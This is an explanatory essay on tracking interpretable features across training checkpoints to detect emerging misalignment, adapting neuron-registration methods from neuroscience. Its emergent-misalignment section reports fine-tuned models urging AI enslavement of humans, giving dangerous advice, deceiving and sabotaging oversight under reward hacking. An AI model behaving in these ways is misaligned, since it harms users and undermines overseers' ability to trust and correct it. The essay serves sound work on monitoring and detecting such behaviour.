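# Matching interpretable features across training checkpoints to detect emerging behaviours

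## Why features must be identified again at each checkpoint

A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each training step changes them slightly. Teams save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints let a team restart a crashed run, and together they also form a record of how the model came to behave as it does.

A team that saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps may want to know, while training is still running, whether something new and unwanted is forming inside the model. It could give each checkpoint a set of test questions and grade the answers, but this only catches what somebody thought to ask about. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated testing is also expensive. Every run already produces the loss, a measure of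 the model's error in predicting text, but the loss gives little sign of a turn towards harmful behaviour. These limits have led to interest in comparing the insides of successive checkpoints. The comparison is difficult because one of the main tools for looking inside a model produces a new, separately numbered list of features each time a team applies it.

Checkpoints can come from any stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to give the model a particular skill or style. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score for each answer determines how the weights change.

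### Activations and the directions within them

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

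where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, a block that works on each token's vector separately. The starting value $r^{(0)}$ is the vector the model stores for the token itself. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token are an activation. In the mid-sized models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, with 7 to 9 billion weights, an activation in the residual stream has 3,584 or 4,096 entries.

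On the standard account, directions in the activation space carry meaning. The activation moves along one direction when the text is in French, for example, and along another when a sentence is a question. A single entry of the activation usually means little by itself. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, which seems too few for everything a language model has learned, but it has room for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) traces this to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result in geometry which implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. This arrangement is called superposition. It causes interference, since an active direction also registers faintly along its neighbours,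 but the interference is tolerable as long as few directions are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, and added that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers run the language model over a large sample of text, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation out of a few directions at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline version as

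$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The input $x$ is an activation with $d$ entries. The encoder, on the top line, subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, multiplies by an $n \times d$ matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, adds a second offset $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The result is the sparse code $z$, which has one number for each of the $n$ features. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. The decoder, on the middle line, turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$. Column $j$ of its $d \times n$ matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises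 the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the code. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, which drives the numbers in the code towards zero.

Many recent SAEs use a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty. The encoder computes all $n$ values, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

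*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE as picking $K$ vectors out of $n$ and using their weighted sum to rebuild the input.

The full set of $n$ features is the SAE's dictionary, and dictionaries vary widely in size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with 16,384 features and $K = 64$ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 using 40 billion tokens, which gives some idea of the compute needed to fit a new dictionary at every checkpoint. Even that dictionary lost information. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with its reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. A dictionary therefore captures only part of what is in the model, and it can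 miss something new.

### Why feature 4,012 is not feature 4,012

Suppose that feature 4,012 in the dictionary for step 20,000 is active on French legal prose. The team trains a second SAE on the checkpoint from step 20,500 and finds that its feature 4,012 is active on closing brackets in computer code. The model's representation of French legal prose may not have changed, and the feature for it may now be number 11,307.

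The reason is visible in the decoder. Written out, with $d_j$ for the decoder direction of feature $j$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j d_j$$

and a sum comes out the same in any order. Shuffle the rows of the encoder matrix (with its offsets, if it has any) and the columns of the decoder matrix in the same way, and every reconstruction is identical, as Peter and Søgaard show. The loss is identical too, so nothing in training favours one numbering over another. For 16,384 features, the number of equally good orderings runs to more than 61,000 digits. If two SAEs found exactly the same 16,384 features and listed them in independent random orders, then on average one feature would keep its number.

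Even when features are sorted, their numbers can change between checkpoints. Peter and Søgaard sort theirs by average squared activation, which is useful for trimming a dictionary, but a new, highly active feature near the top moves every feature below it down a place. Published feature numbers are often ranks of this kind. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, discuss a "toxic persona" feature numbered 10 out of 2.1 million. The number means only that the feature's activity had the tenth-largest average increase across a set of fine-tuned models.

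Even if features were numbered the same way at every checkpoint, they would have to be identified again because the model itself changes. Its weights differ between checkpoints, so the same sentence produces different activations, and a concept's direction may have turned. The layers that read the direction have changed too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this second change in Pythia-1B, an open model with public checkpoints from the whole of its pre-training. The final activation that the model computes at step 1,000 for the words "The keys to the cabinet" favours the wrong continuation, *is*, when decoded with that checkpoint's own output matrix, but favours *are* when decoded with the finished model's output matrix. So even if a direction stays the same, its effect on the model's output can change. In the Pythia models, the output matrix reorganises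 mostly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pre-training, so the model can change much more between some evenly spaced checkpoints than between others.

The dictionary also changes, because the team trains a new one at each checkpoint. SAE training starts from random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts learn partly different features, which is called seed noise. A feature at step 20,500 with no counterpart at step 20,000 may therefore be new in the model or only in the dictionary, and comparing the two feature lists is not enough to tell which.

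*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) holds that separately trained SAEs rule out direct comparison between stages of training, while He et al. say only that matching their features is error-prone. The milder claim seems right, because although features can't be matched by their index numbers, they can be compared by their directions or by the text they are active on, and the errors of that comparison can be measured. Both papers avoid the matching by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary shared by many checkpoints.

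### Neurons keep their numbers

A more radical way to avoid the problem is to give up dictionaries. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP blocks has a fixed position in the weights, so neuron 4,012 of a given layer is in the same position at every checkpoint. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model directly with the same neuron in the model before fine-tuning.

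Researchers had largely stopped using neurons as units of analysis because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. The case against neurons has weakened considerably in 2026. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that neurons give as compact an account as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata goes furthest in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that the classic examples of superposition were misreadings.

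Tracking neurons by number is a serious alternative to feature matching in the MLP blocks, but less clearly so in the residual stream, where most of the dictionaries discussed here are used. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts superposition in neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. What a neuron detects can also change during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone tracking that neuron by number would still need to update its description as it changed.

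### The main test case: emergent misalignment

To test whether any such tracking gives early warning, researchers need training runs in which something bad develops fairly reliably and at a point they can identify. Since 2025 they have mostly used emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it that year. *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, from The Decoder, reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reprints one example, a request for a form where users can enter a short biography, a location and a website, answered with a small Python web application. The request has nothing to do with power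 or hurting anybody. Yet on unrelated questions the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively.

Fine-tuning on code does not always produce emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned four models from the GPT and Qwen families twice each with the same recipe, once on Betley's insecure code and once on matching secure code. Alignment scores fell in all four after the insecure code. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found no such misalignment after training on correct code. They also found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect. When a user asked a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded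 wrong answers, and in that case the misalignment grew as training went on.

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the GPT-4o result, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, but cites earlier work that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Emergent misalignment is also an imperfect stand-in for what a training team fears. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, where a model earns its score by exploiting flaws in the grading, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Emergent misalignment is nonetheless practical to study because the fine-tuning runs are short. Nghiem and colleagues could take a measurement every 10 steps and grade the model's answers at the same points, which shows when the behaviour changes and whether an internal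 signal comes before or after it.

A team must first match the features in one checkpoint's dictionary to those in the next, a step called registration, and estimate how often the matches are wrong. With the matches and their error rate, it can identify which features appeared, disappeared, merged, split or drifted. It then intervenes on the changed features to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. For those that do, it sets an alarm and measures how many training steps of warning the alarm gives.

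## How neuroscientists recognise the same neuron from one day to the next

Neuroscientists faced the registration problem well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, because they wanted to see how single neurons change as an animal learns. Many of them use calcium imaging. The neurons under study make a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and a microscope films a patch of brain through a small window or lens in the skull. Software then breaks the film down into separate cells. Giovannucci, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *CaImAn an open source tool for scalable calcium imaging data analysis*, treat the film as a sum:

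$$Y \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i c_i^{\top} + B$$

Here $Y$ has a row for each pixel and a column for each frame. The vector $a_i$ is the footprint of cell $i$, the patch of pixels it lights up. The trace $c_i$ gives the cell's brightness in each frame, and $B$ is background glow. The sum has much the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, and the index $i$ given to a cell is as arbitrary as the index of an SAE feature.

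### Comparing shapes with CellReg

*Tracking the Same Neurons across Multiple Days in Ca2+ Imaging Data* (Sheintuch, Rubin and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, now known as CellReg, because existing ways of matching cells did not estimate their error rates. According to the software's public page, zivlab's *Cell registration across multiple sessions in large-scale calcium imaging data*, CellReg uses only the footprints from each session, not the traces.

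The first step is to line up the images, since the microscope never returns to exactly the same position. CellReg shifts and rotates the images from each session to fit those from a reference session. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv, 2022), a later study of nine mice, used session 1 as the reference and chose the alignment that best matched the cells' centres across sessions.

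They then took pairs of cells from different sessions whose centres lay within 14 micrometres of each other, and correlated the two footprints pixel by pixel. The distance limit excludes many false pairs before any footprints are compared. Two sessions with 400 cells each contain 160,000 possible pairs, of which at most 400 are true matches. A method that compared every pair and wrongly accepted 1% of the false ones would produce about 1,600 false matches.

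Nobody has labelled the remaining pairs as right or wrong, so CellReg has to work from the scores alone. If the recording is good, a histogram of the correlations has two humps: a high one from pairs that are the same cell and a lower one from pairs that are merely neighbours. CellReg models the distribution of the correlation $s$ as a mixture of the two:

$$p(s) = w\,f_{\mathrm{same}}(s) + (1-w)\,f_{\mathrm{diff}}(s)$$

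The weight $w$ is the share of pairs that are the same cell. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, who adapted the method to much larger recordings, used a lognormal curve for $f_{\mathrm{same}}$ and a beta curve for $f_{\mathrm{diff}}$, and fitted them separately for each mouse. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a pair with correlation $s$ is one cell seen twice:

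$$P_{\mathrm{same}}(s) = \frac{w\,f_{\mathrm{same}}(s)}{w\,f_{\mathrm{same}}(s) + (1-w)\,f_{\mathrm{diff}}(s)}$$

Suppose that 30% of neighbouring pairs are the same cell, and that at a correlation of 0.8 the same-cell curve has a height of 4 and the different-cell curve a height of 0.2. Then $P_{\mathrm{same}} = 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.14)$, or about 0.90.

The same two curves supply the error rates. If the method accepts every pair with a correlation above some cut-off $s^*$, then

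$$\mathrm{FN} = \int_{-1}^{s^*} f_{\mathrm{same}}(s)\,ds, \qquad \mathrm{FP} = \int_{s^*}^{1} f_{\mathrm{diff}}(s)\,ds$$

where FN, the false-negative rate, is the share of same-cell pairs that the method misses, and FP, the false-positive rate, is the share of different-cell pairs that it accepts. Sheintuch and colleagues accepted pairs with $P_{\mathrm{same}}$ of at least 0.5. That is the point where the two weighted curves cross, and if the curves are right it gives the fewest wrong decisions in total. A higher threshold would give fewer false matches and more missed ones. For a training team the two mistakes have different costs, because a missed match makes an old feature look new, while a false match can hide a new one.

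Pairwise decisions can still contradict each other. A cell on day 1 may match one on day 2, which matches one on day 3, although the day 1 and day 3 cells don't match. CellReg's last stage therefore clusters the cells to give each one a single identity across all sessions. In the version Peters and colleagues used, the program repeatedly accepts the most probable pair and sets it aside, until no remaining pair reaches a probability of 0.5. Any cell left over starts a new cluster. The program then moves cells between clusters until no move improves the result.

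In their original 2017 work, Sheintuch and colleagues estimated error rates below 5%. This figure depends on the model because they calculated it from the fitted curves, not from cells of known identity. If the two humps overlap too much or have the wrong shape, both the matches and the estimated error rate become less reliable.

### How many cells go missing

Even with good matching, a large share of cells can't be followed for long. Giovannucci and colleagues tracked neurons in mouse cortex over six daily sessions. They found 373 to 453 active cells in each session and 686 distinct cells in total.

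| Sessions in which a cell appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 172 | 108 | 70 | 92 | 82 | 162 |

The largest groups are the cells that appeared in only one session and the cells that appeared in every session. The 162 cells that appeared in every session are 24% of all the cells ever seen but 43% of those in the last session, so how bad the loss looks depends on the denominator. Any statement that a certain percentage of features "survive" training would have the same ambiguity.

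Peters and colleagues followed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. They could match about half the cells between any two sessions, and about $100/N$ per cent across $N$ sessions, so roughly 7% across all 14. This decline is much slower than if each extra session had lost half of the remaining cells, which would have left only about one in 8,000 by the end. The fraction did not depend on which sessions they chose, which suggests that many cells drop out and come back. If most cells left for good, sessions far apart would share fewer of them.

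Matching has worked much better in other recordings. Muysers, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, matched 82.9% of neurons in mouse prefrontal cortex between consecutive days, and found 47.8% active on all 13 recording days. They report that these persistent neurons kept a stable response to the animal's route through a maze, whereas Peters and colleagues found that the population's response to each place barely resembled the original by the end. The brain areas and tasks differ, so both results may be right. But choosing only cells that are active every day could also favour stable ones, and reporting only on features that can be followed through a whole training run would risk the same bias.

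### Matching by the pattern of neighbours

Shape matching depends on good alignment, but small head-mounted microscopes are often rotated or shifted between sessions. *Stars2Cells* (Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from astronomy, where software identifies an unknown patch of sky from the arrangement of its stars. The program discards the cells' footprints and keeps only the position of each cell's centre.

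It works with groups of four neurons. In each group it takes the two that are furthest apart, $A$ and $B$, at a distance $L$. It then measures where the other two, $C$ and $D$, lie along the line $AB$ and at right angles to it, and divides by $L$:

$$q = \left(\frac{x_C}{L},\ \frac{y_C}{L},\ \frac{x_D}{L},\ \frac{y_D}{L}\right)$$

Moving, rotating or evenly enlarging the whole image leaves these four numbers unchanged. The program looks for groups with nearly the same $q$ in both sessions and discards any that imply a different shift and rotation from the majority. Each remaining group counts as a vote for the neuron pairs in it. The Hungarian algorithm then uses the votes to find the best overall one-to-one matching.

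On 1,262 simulated pairs of sessions, Stars2Cells had an F1 score of 98.4%, compared with 36.0% for footprint matching of the CellReg kind. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches that are found. Giving the footprint method perfectly stable cell shapes raised its score only to 36.2%, so its errors came from rotation, drift and missing cells. However, the team that developed Stars2Cells also built the simulation, which includes many of the disturbances the method was designed to withstand. In recordings from six rats, Stars2Cells matched 41.6% of the first session's neurons across four sessions, and footprint matching matched 13.0%. These figures don't show whether the matches are correct because, as Peden-Asarch and colleagues acknowledge, no real recording has a complete set of known matches to check against.

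### Electrodes, and matches that must be false

Other laboratories record with electrodes, which pick up the voltage spike a neuron produces when it fires. A modern probe has hundreds of recording sites, so each neuron leaves a characteristic waveform across several of them. *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes* (van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues, 2024) presents UnitMatch, a program that matches neurons across days using only each neuron's average waveform.

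UnitMatch compares two waveforms on six measures, including their shape, their size and how quickly they fade with distance. To get examples of true matches, it splits every session in half and pairs each neuron with itself across the halves. These matches are already fairly certain, because the spike-sorting software treated the session as one recording. UnitMatch uses neighbouring neurons as examples of false matches. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the six measures as independent, then estimates the probability that two waveforms match, and UnitMatch accepts pairs above 0.5. The labelled examples give UnitMatch a firmer basis than CellReg, which has to infer what true and false matches look like from unlabelled pairs across sessions.

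UnitMatch matched a median of 42% of neurons across consecutive days. Van Beest and colleagues also ran it on recordings in which the probe was removed and reinserted each day, which left almost no chance of finding the same neuron again, and it matched 1.9%. This low figure is good evidence that most of the 42% are correct matches.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings*, tested their program, DANT, even more strictly. They took recordings from two parallel prongs of one probe and relabelled them as if they came from a single prong on alternating days. The two prongs record different neurons, so every match between them was false. These false matches made up 3.8% of DANT's total and 4.9% of UnitMatch's, even though DANT found more matches overall. In a recording of 18 sessions, DANT identified 533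 neurons, 56 of which were present in every session.

A simpler check is to test whether a finding depends on matching exactly the right cell. *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons* used CellReg and made two deliberately wrong lists of matched neurons for comparison, one with the partners shuffled and the other with every neuron in one session replaced by its closest neighbour. The neighbour list is the more demanding control because picking a neighbouring cell is the most likely registration error.

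### The rule against circularity

SCOUT (Johnston, Grieco and colleagues, 2022) uses more information than these programs, comparing the cells' activity as well as their shapes. This may well improve the matching, but if cells are matched by their activity, the same data cannot then be used to measure how stable that activity is. For example, if a program accepts only pairs whose activity correlates above 0.8, every matched cell will look stable, and a cell whose activity changes will appear as one cell that vanished and another that arrived. Peden-Asarch and colleagues call this a tautology, and van Beest and colleagues advise against using activity for matching unless there is reason to believe that it is constant.

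Activity can still serve as a check afterwards. Van Beest and colleagues matched neurons by waveform, then found that the matched pairs also had similar spike timing and similar responses to a set of photographs. This agreement supports the matches because the program hadn't used spike timing or those responses to make them. Disagreement is harder to interpret. When Huang and colleagues inspected DANT's clusters by eye, they found one in which four recordings showed a neuron firing while the rat held a lever and eight showed it firing before the rat poked its nose into a port. They judged that the program had merged two neurons, so they split the cluster. They may be right, as neurons in those regions tend to keep their responses from day to day. But a single neuron that had changed its role would have looked the same, and anyone who corrects matches in this way can no longer use them to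 show that roles are stable.

Huang and colleagues are more careful in the DANT program itself, which uses responses to the task to estimate how far the probe has moved but leaves them out of the final matching. The final matching still uses a measure of spike timing, so DANT could not fairly be used to show that spike timing is stable.

### From cells to features

Neurons were the test material for all of these methods, so their use on SAE features is an inference from the likeness of the two problems. The main correspondences are these:

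| Recordings of neurons | Dictionaries from successive checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Session | Checkpoint |
| Cell shape (footprint or waveform) | Decoder direction |
| Activity | Activation profile |
| Silent cell | Feature inactive on the sampled tokens |
| Reference session | Anchor checkpoint, to which the others are matched |
| Neighbouring cells | Features with similar decoder directions |

The shape of a neuron's footprint is closely analogous to a feature's decoder direction. Peters and colleagues scored two footprints by their normalised inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the same calculation works on decoder directions. The circularity rule also applies to features, so a team that matches them by decoder direction can then test whether they have begun to respond to different text, while a team that matches them by activation profile can test whether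 their directions have changed.

The separation is less clean in an SAE than in a brain, however. A neuron's position under the microscope does not determine when it fires, but an SAE computes each feature's activity from the activation vector, using encoder weights that may be close to the feature's decoder direction. Matching features by decoder direction therefore uses some information about what they respond to.

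Researchers often lose track of a neuron because it is inactive during a session, and calcium imaging finds only active cells. Peden-Asarch and colleagues therefore treat their 41.6% as a lower bound on how many neurons persisted. A feature for French legal prose would likewise seem to have disappeared if the text sample at the next checkpoint contained none. A training team has an advantage here because it can show every checkpoint exactly the same tokens, while a mouse's experience is never exactly the same in two sessions. When Peden-Asarch and colleagues tried to match 1,000 simulated neurons by correlating their traces across sessions, they did no better than chance. Activation profiles over a fixed sample of text should identify features far better than that, so matching on them is more tempting and the circularity rule is easier to break.

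Sheintuch and colleagues used the first session as the anchor for alignment and Peters and colleagues used the middle one, but the middle of a training run can't be identified until the run ends. The method of Giovannucci and colleagues is more suitable. Their program keeps a list of every cell seen so far and matches each new session to the list, so a cell can disappear and return without losing its identity. Running the sessions in reverse order gave the same number of cells, 686, with very similar matches. Checkpoint matching would have to drop Peters and colleagues' rule of discarding any cell that appears in only one session. The rule is a sensible way to remove noise from a finished experiment, but at the latest checkpoint it would discard every feature that had just formed.

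Alignment looks like the riskiest part of the transfer. Shifting and rotating a flat image takes three numbers, but rotating a model's 4,096-dimensional activation space takes about 8.4 million. Fitting that many parameters can create spurious agreement. Peters and colleagues looked for the rotation that best mapped one session's neural population responses onto another's. It raised the correlation between sessions from 0.334 to 0.979, which suggests that the relations between responses had survived while single neurons changed. But a rotation fitted to scrambled data still produced a correlation of 0.497, higher than that of the real data without rotation. A team that rotates one checkpoint onto another would need a similar scrambled control.

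Matching features by the pattern of their neighbours could still work when the whole space rotates, because the angles among a group of decoder directions stay the same. It would not help if different parts of the space moved differently. Growing brains present a similar difficulty. *Longitudinal tracking of neuronal activity from the same cells* reports that in young animals, CellReg's standard alignment stopped with an error, and its more flexible setting found no cell it could follow across all days. Features may be just as hard to match across the burst of reorganisation early in pre-training.

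### Where the comparison fails

When CellReg gives a pair of footprints a probability of 0.9, there is a fact about whether they belong to one cell, even if nobody can determine it, because neurons exist independently of the recording. A feature, however, exists only relative to a fitted dictionary. If the team had trained a larger SAE on the same checkpoint, the single feature for French legal prose might have been two, one for contracts and one for statutes, and there may be no fact about which of them is the same as the original feature. A $P_{\mathrm{same}}$ for features would therefore measure how similar two descriptions of a model are, rather than the probability that two features are the same.

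The mixture model could fail for the same reason. It needs every pair to be either the same or different, with a visible gap between the scores of the two groups. Features that partly overlap would fill that gap, but the program would still fit two curves and report an error rate.

Neurons also don't merge or divide from one day to the next. If a program finds two cells where it found one before, it is because of an error in separating the cells, so it is reasonable to match each cell to at most one cell on another day. In a model, two features may really merge into one, and strict one-to-one matching would record this as one feature persisting and the other disappearing.

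Controls with a known answer are also harder to build for features than for neurons. Huang and colleagues could be certain that no neuron was recorded on both prongs of their probe, so any match between the prongs was false. The nearest equivalent for features would be to match the dictionaries of two unrelated language models, but both models probably have a feature for French, for example, so a match between them could be correct.

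## Matching dictionaries that were trained separately

The most direct way to follow features through a training run is to fit a separate SAE to every checkpoint and pair up the features afterwards. A team can do this without planning ahead, using any checkpoints it has kept. If two dictionaries have 16,384 features each, scoring every old feature against every new one gives about 268 million scores, from which the team picks its matches. The number of births and deaths it reports depends on how it scores pairs, how it picks matches and the lowest score it accepts.

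### Comparing directions

The cheapest score is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. For old feature $i$ with direction $d_i$ and new feature $j$ with direction $d'_j$, it is

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024) has a clear example of a match and a non-match, from SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. A feature for the word "with" in the larger SAE has a cosine of 0.99 with one in the smaller SAE, and both are strongly active on that word. The larger SAE also has a feature for "make sure", but its nearest neighbour in the smaller one reaches only 0.35 and responds to words like "suggest" and "note".

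Encoder weights also define a direction for each feature, but they seem to be a poor basis for matching. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) found that matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well as matching on both sets, while matching on encoder weights alone worked badly.

Even two unrelated dictionaries will have best scores above zero, because each feature is compared with thousands of candidates. Among $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best cosine is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$. For 16,384 features this is about 0.16 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares real dictionaries with a chance level of this kind. In a toy transformer with 128 dimensions, dictionaries from different random starts reached an average best cosine of 0.73, only 2.44 times chance.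 The reconstruction error had levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity went on rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A team that stops training its SAEs once they reconstruct well may therefore be comparing dictionaries that are still changing.

Cosine matching fails when the model's feature directions rotate during training. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia-70M run at one layer. An SAE's fraction of variance explained was 0.91 on its own checkpoint's activations and −0.86 on the other checkpoint's, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. Fitting the single rotation $R$ that best mapped one checkpoint's activations onto the other's raised the score to 0.73.

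The size of that rotation gives an idea of how much harm it would do to matching. McCann measured its distance from no rotation at all as $\lVert R - I \rVert_F = 16.81$, in a space of 512 dimensions. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated self is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(R)}{d} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72$$

So a typical feature that had only rotated would score about 0.72. Many studies accept matches at 0.7 or above, so some features that had only rotated would be counted as lost. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work, since it covers one layer, one run and one pair of checkpoints. The recovery to 0.73 is also weak evidence that the features stayed the same, because random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98 elsewhere in the study. A team could still fit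 a rotation and apply it to the old directions before computing cosines, with the same scrambled control as in the mouse recordings.

A high cosine can also hide changes in what a feature responds to. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, saved copies of a single SAE during its training on a fixed Pythia-160M. The matched decoder directions of consecutive copies never fell below a cosine of 0.984, and even the random starting directions had an average cosine of 0.895 with the finished ones. But the features' activation profiles changed far more, and in a TopK SAE the similarity between the starting and finished profiles was only 0.13.

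One of Yang's two explanations, that decoder directions move very little during SAE training, seems enough by itself. The other, that any direction finds a close partner in a large dictionary, can't be right at the size Yang used, because among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions the best cosine is only about 0.14. The small movement is a danger for checkpoint matching, because if the team starts every SAE from the same random weights, the decoder directions may match closely whatever the model has learned. This might explain why, in McCann's results, dictionaries from independently trained models had average best cosines above 0.9 although the models' activation spaces differed by what looked like a random rotation. Comparing each finished dictionary with its own starting weights would reveal the problem.

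### Comparing activation profiles

The other common score ignores directions. The team runs the same fixed sample of tokens through both checkpoints, records each feature's activation profile and computes the Pearson correlation between profiles:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(a_i(t) - \bar{a}_i\big)\big(b_j(t) - \bar{b}_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(a_i(t) - \bar{a}_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(b_j(t) - \bar{b}_j\big)^2}}$$

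Here $a_i(t)$ is the value of old feature $i$ on token $t$, $b_j(t)$ is the value of new feature $j$ on the same token, and the bars mark averages over the sample. A feature that becomes twice as strong on every token still has a correlation of 1 with its earlier version, so changes in strength need a separate check.

Rotating the activation space doesn't change this correlation. It can also be used between models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, where cosine similarity isn't defined. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used it to pair features of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, with features of Pythia-160M, which has 768. Both models must split text into the same tokens, as checkpoints of one run normally do. Because the highest correlation was not always a convincing match,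 Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that were most active on padding, spaces or punctuation, and pairs that shared no keyword among their five most activating tokens.

Matching by correlation may be especially useful early in pre-training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report that the activation profiles of the most persistent features in two Pythia models had largely settled by step 1,000, when their decoder directions were still nearly random relative to their final directions. They matched these features by activation profile, which favours those with stable profiles, but the result still suggests that cosine matching would have missed many of them.

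The weakness of correlation is rare features. Suppose the sample has 20,000 tokens, the number Stecher and colleagues used, and a feature is active on one token in 100,000. It will probably be inactive throughout the sample, and since its profile is then all zeros, the formula divides by zero. A feature with only a few active tokens has a score, but an unreliable one. If profiles are simply on or off, and rarely on, the correlation is approximately

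$$r_{ij} \approx \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of tokens on which each feature is active and $n_{ij}$ is the number they share. For two features with two active tokens each, the score is about 0 with no shared token, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. Two unrelated features that are each active once, on the same odd token, look identical.

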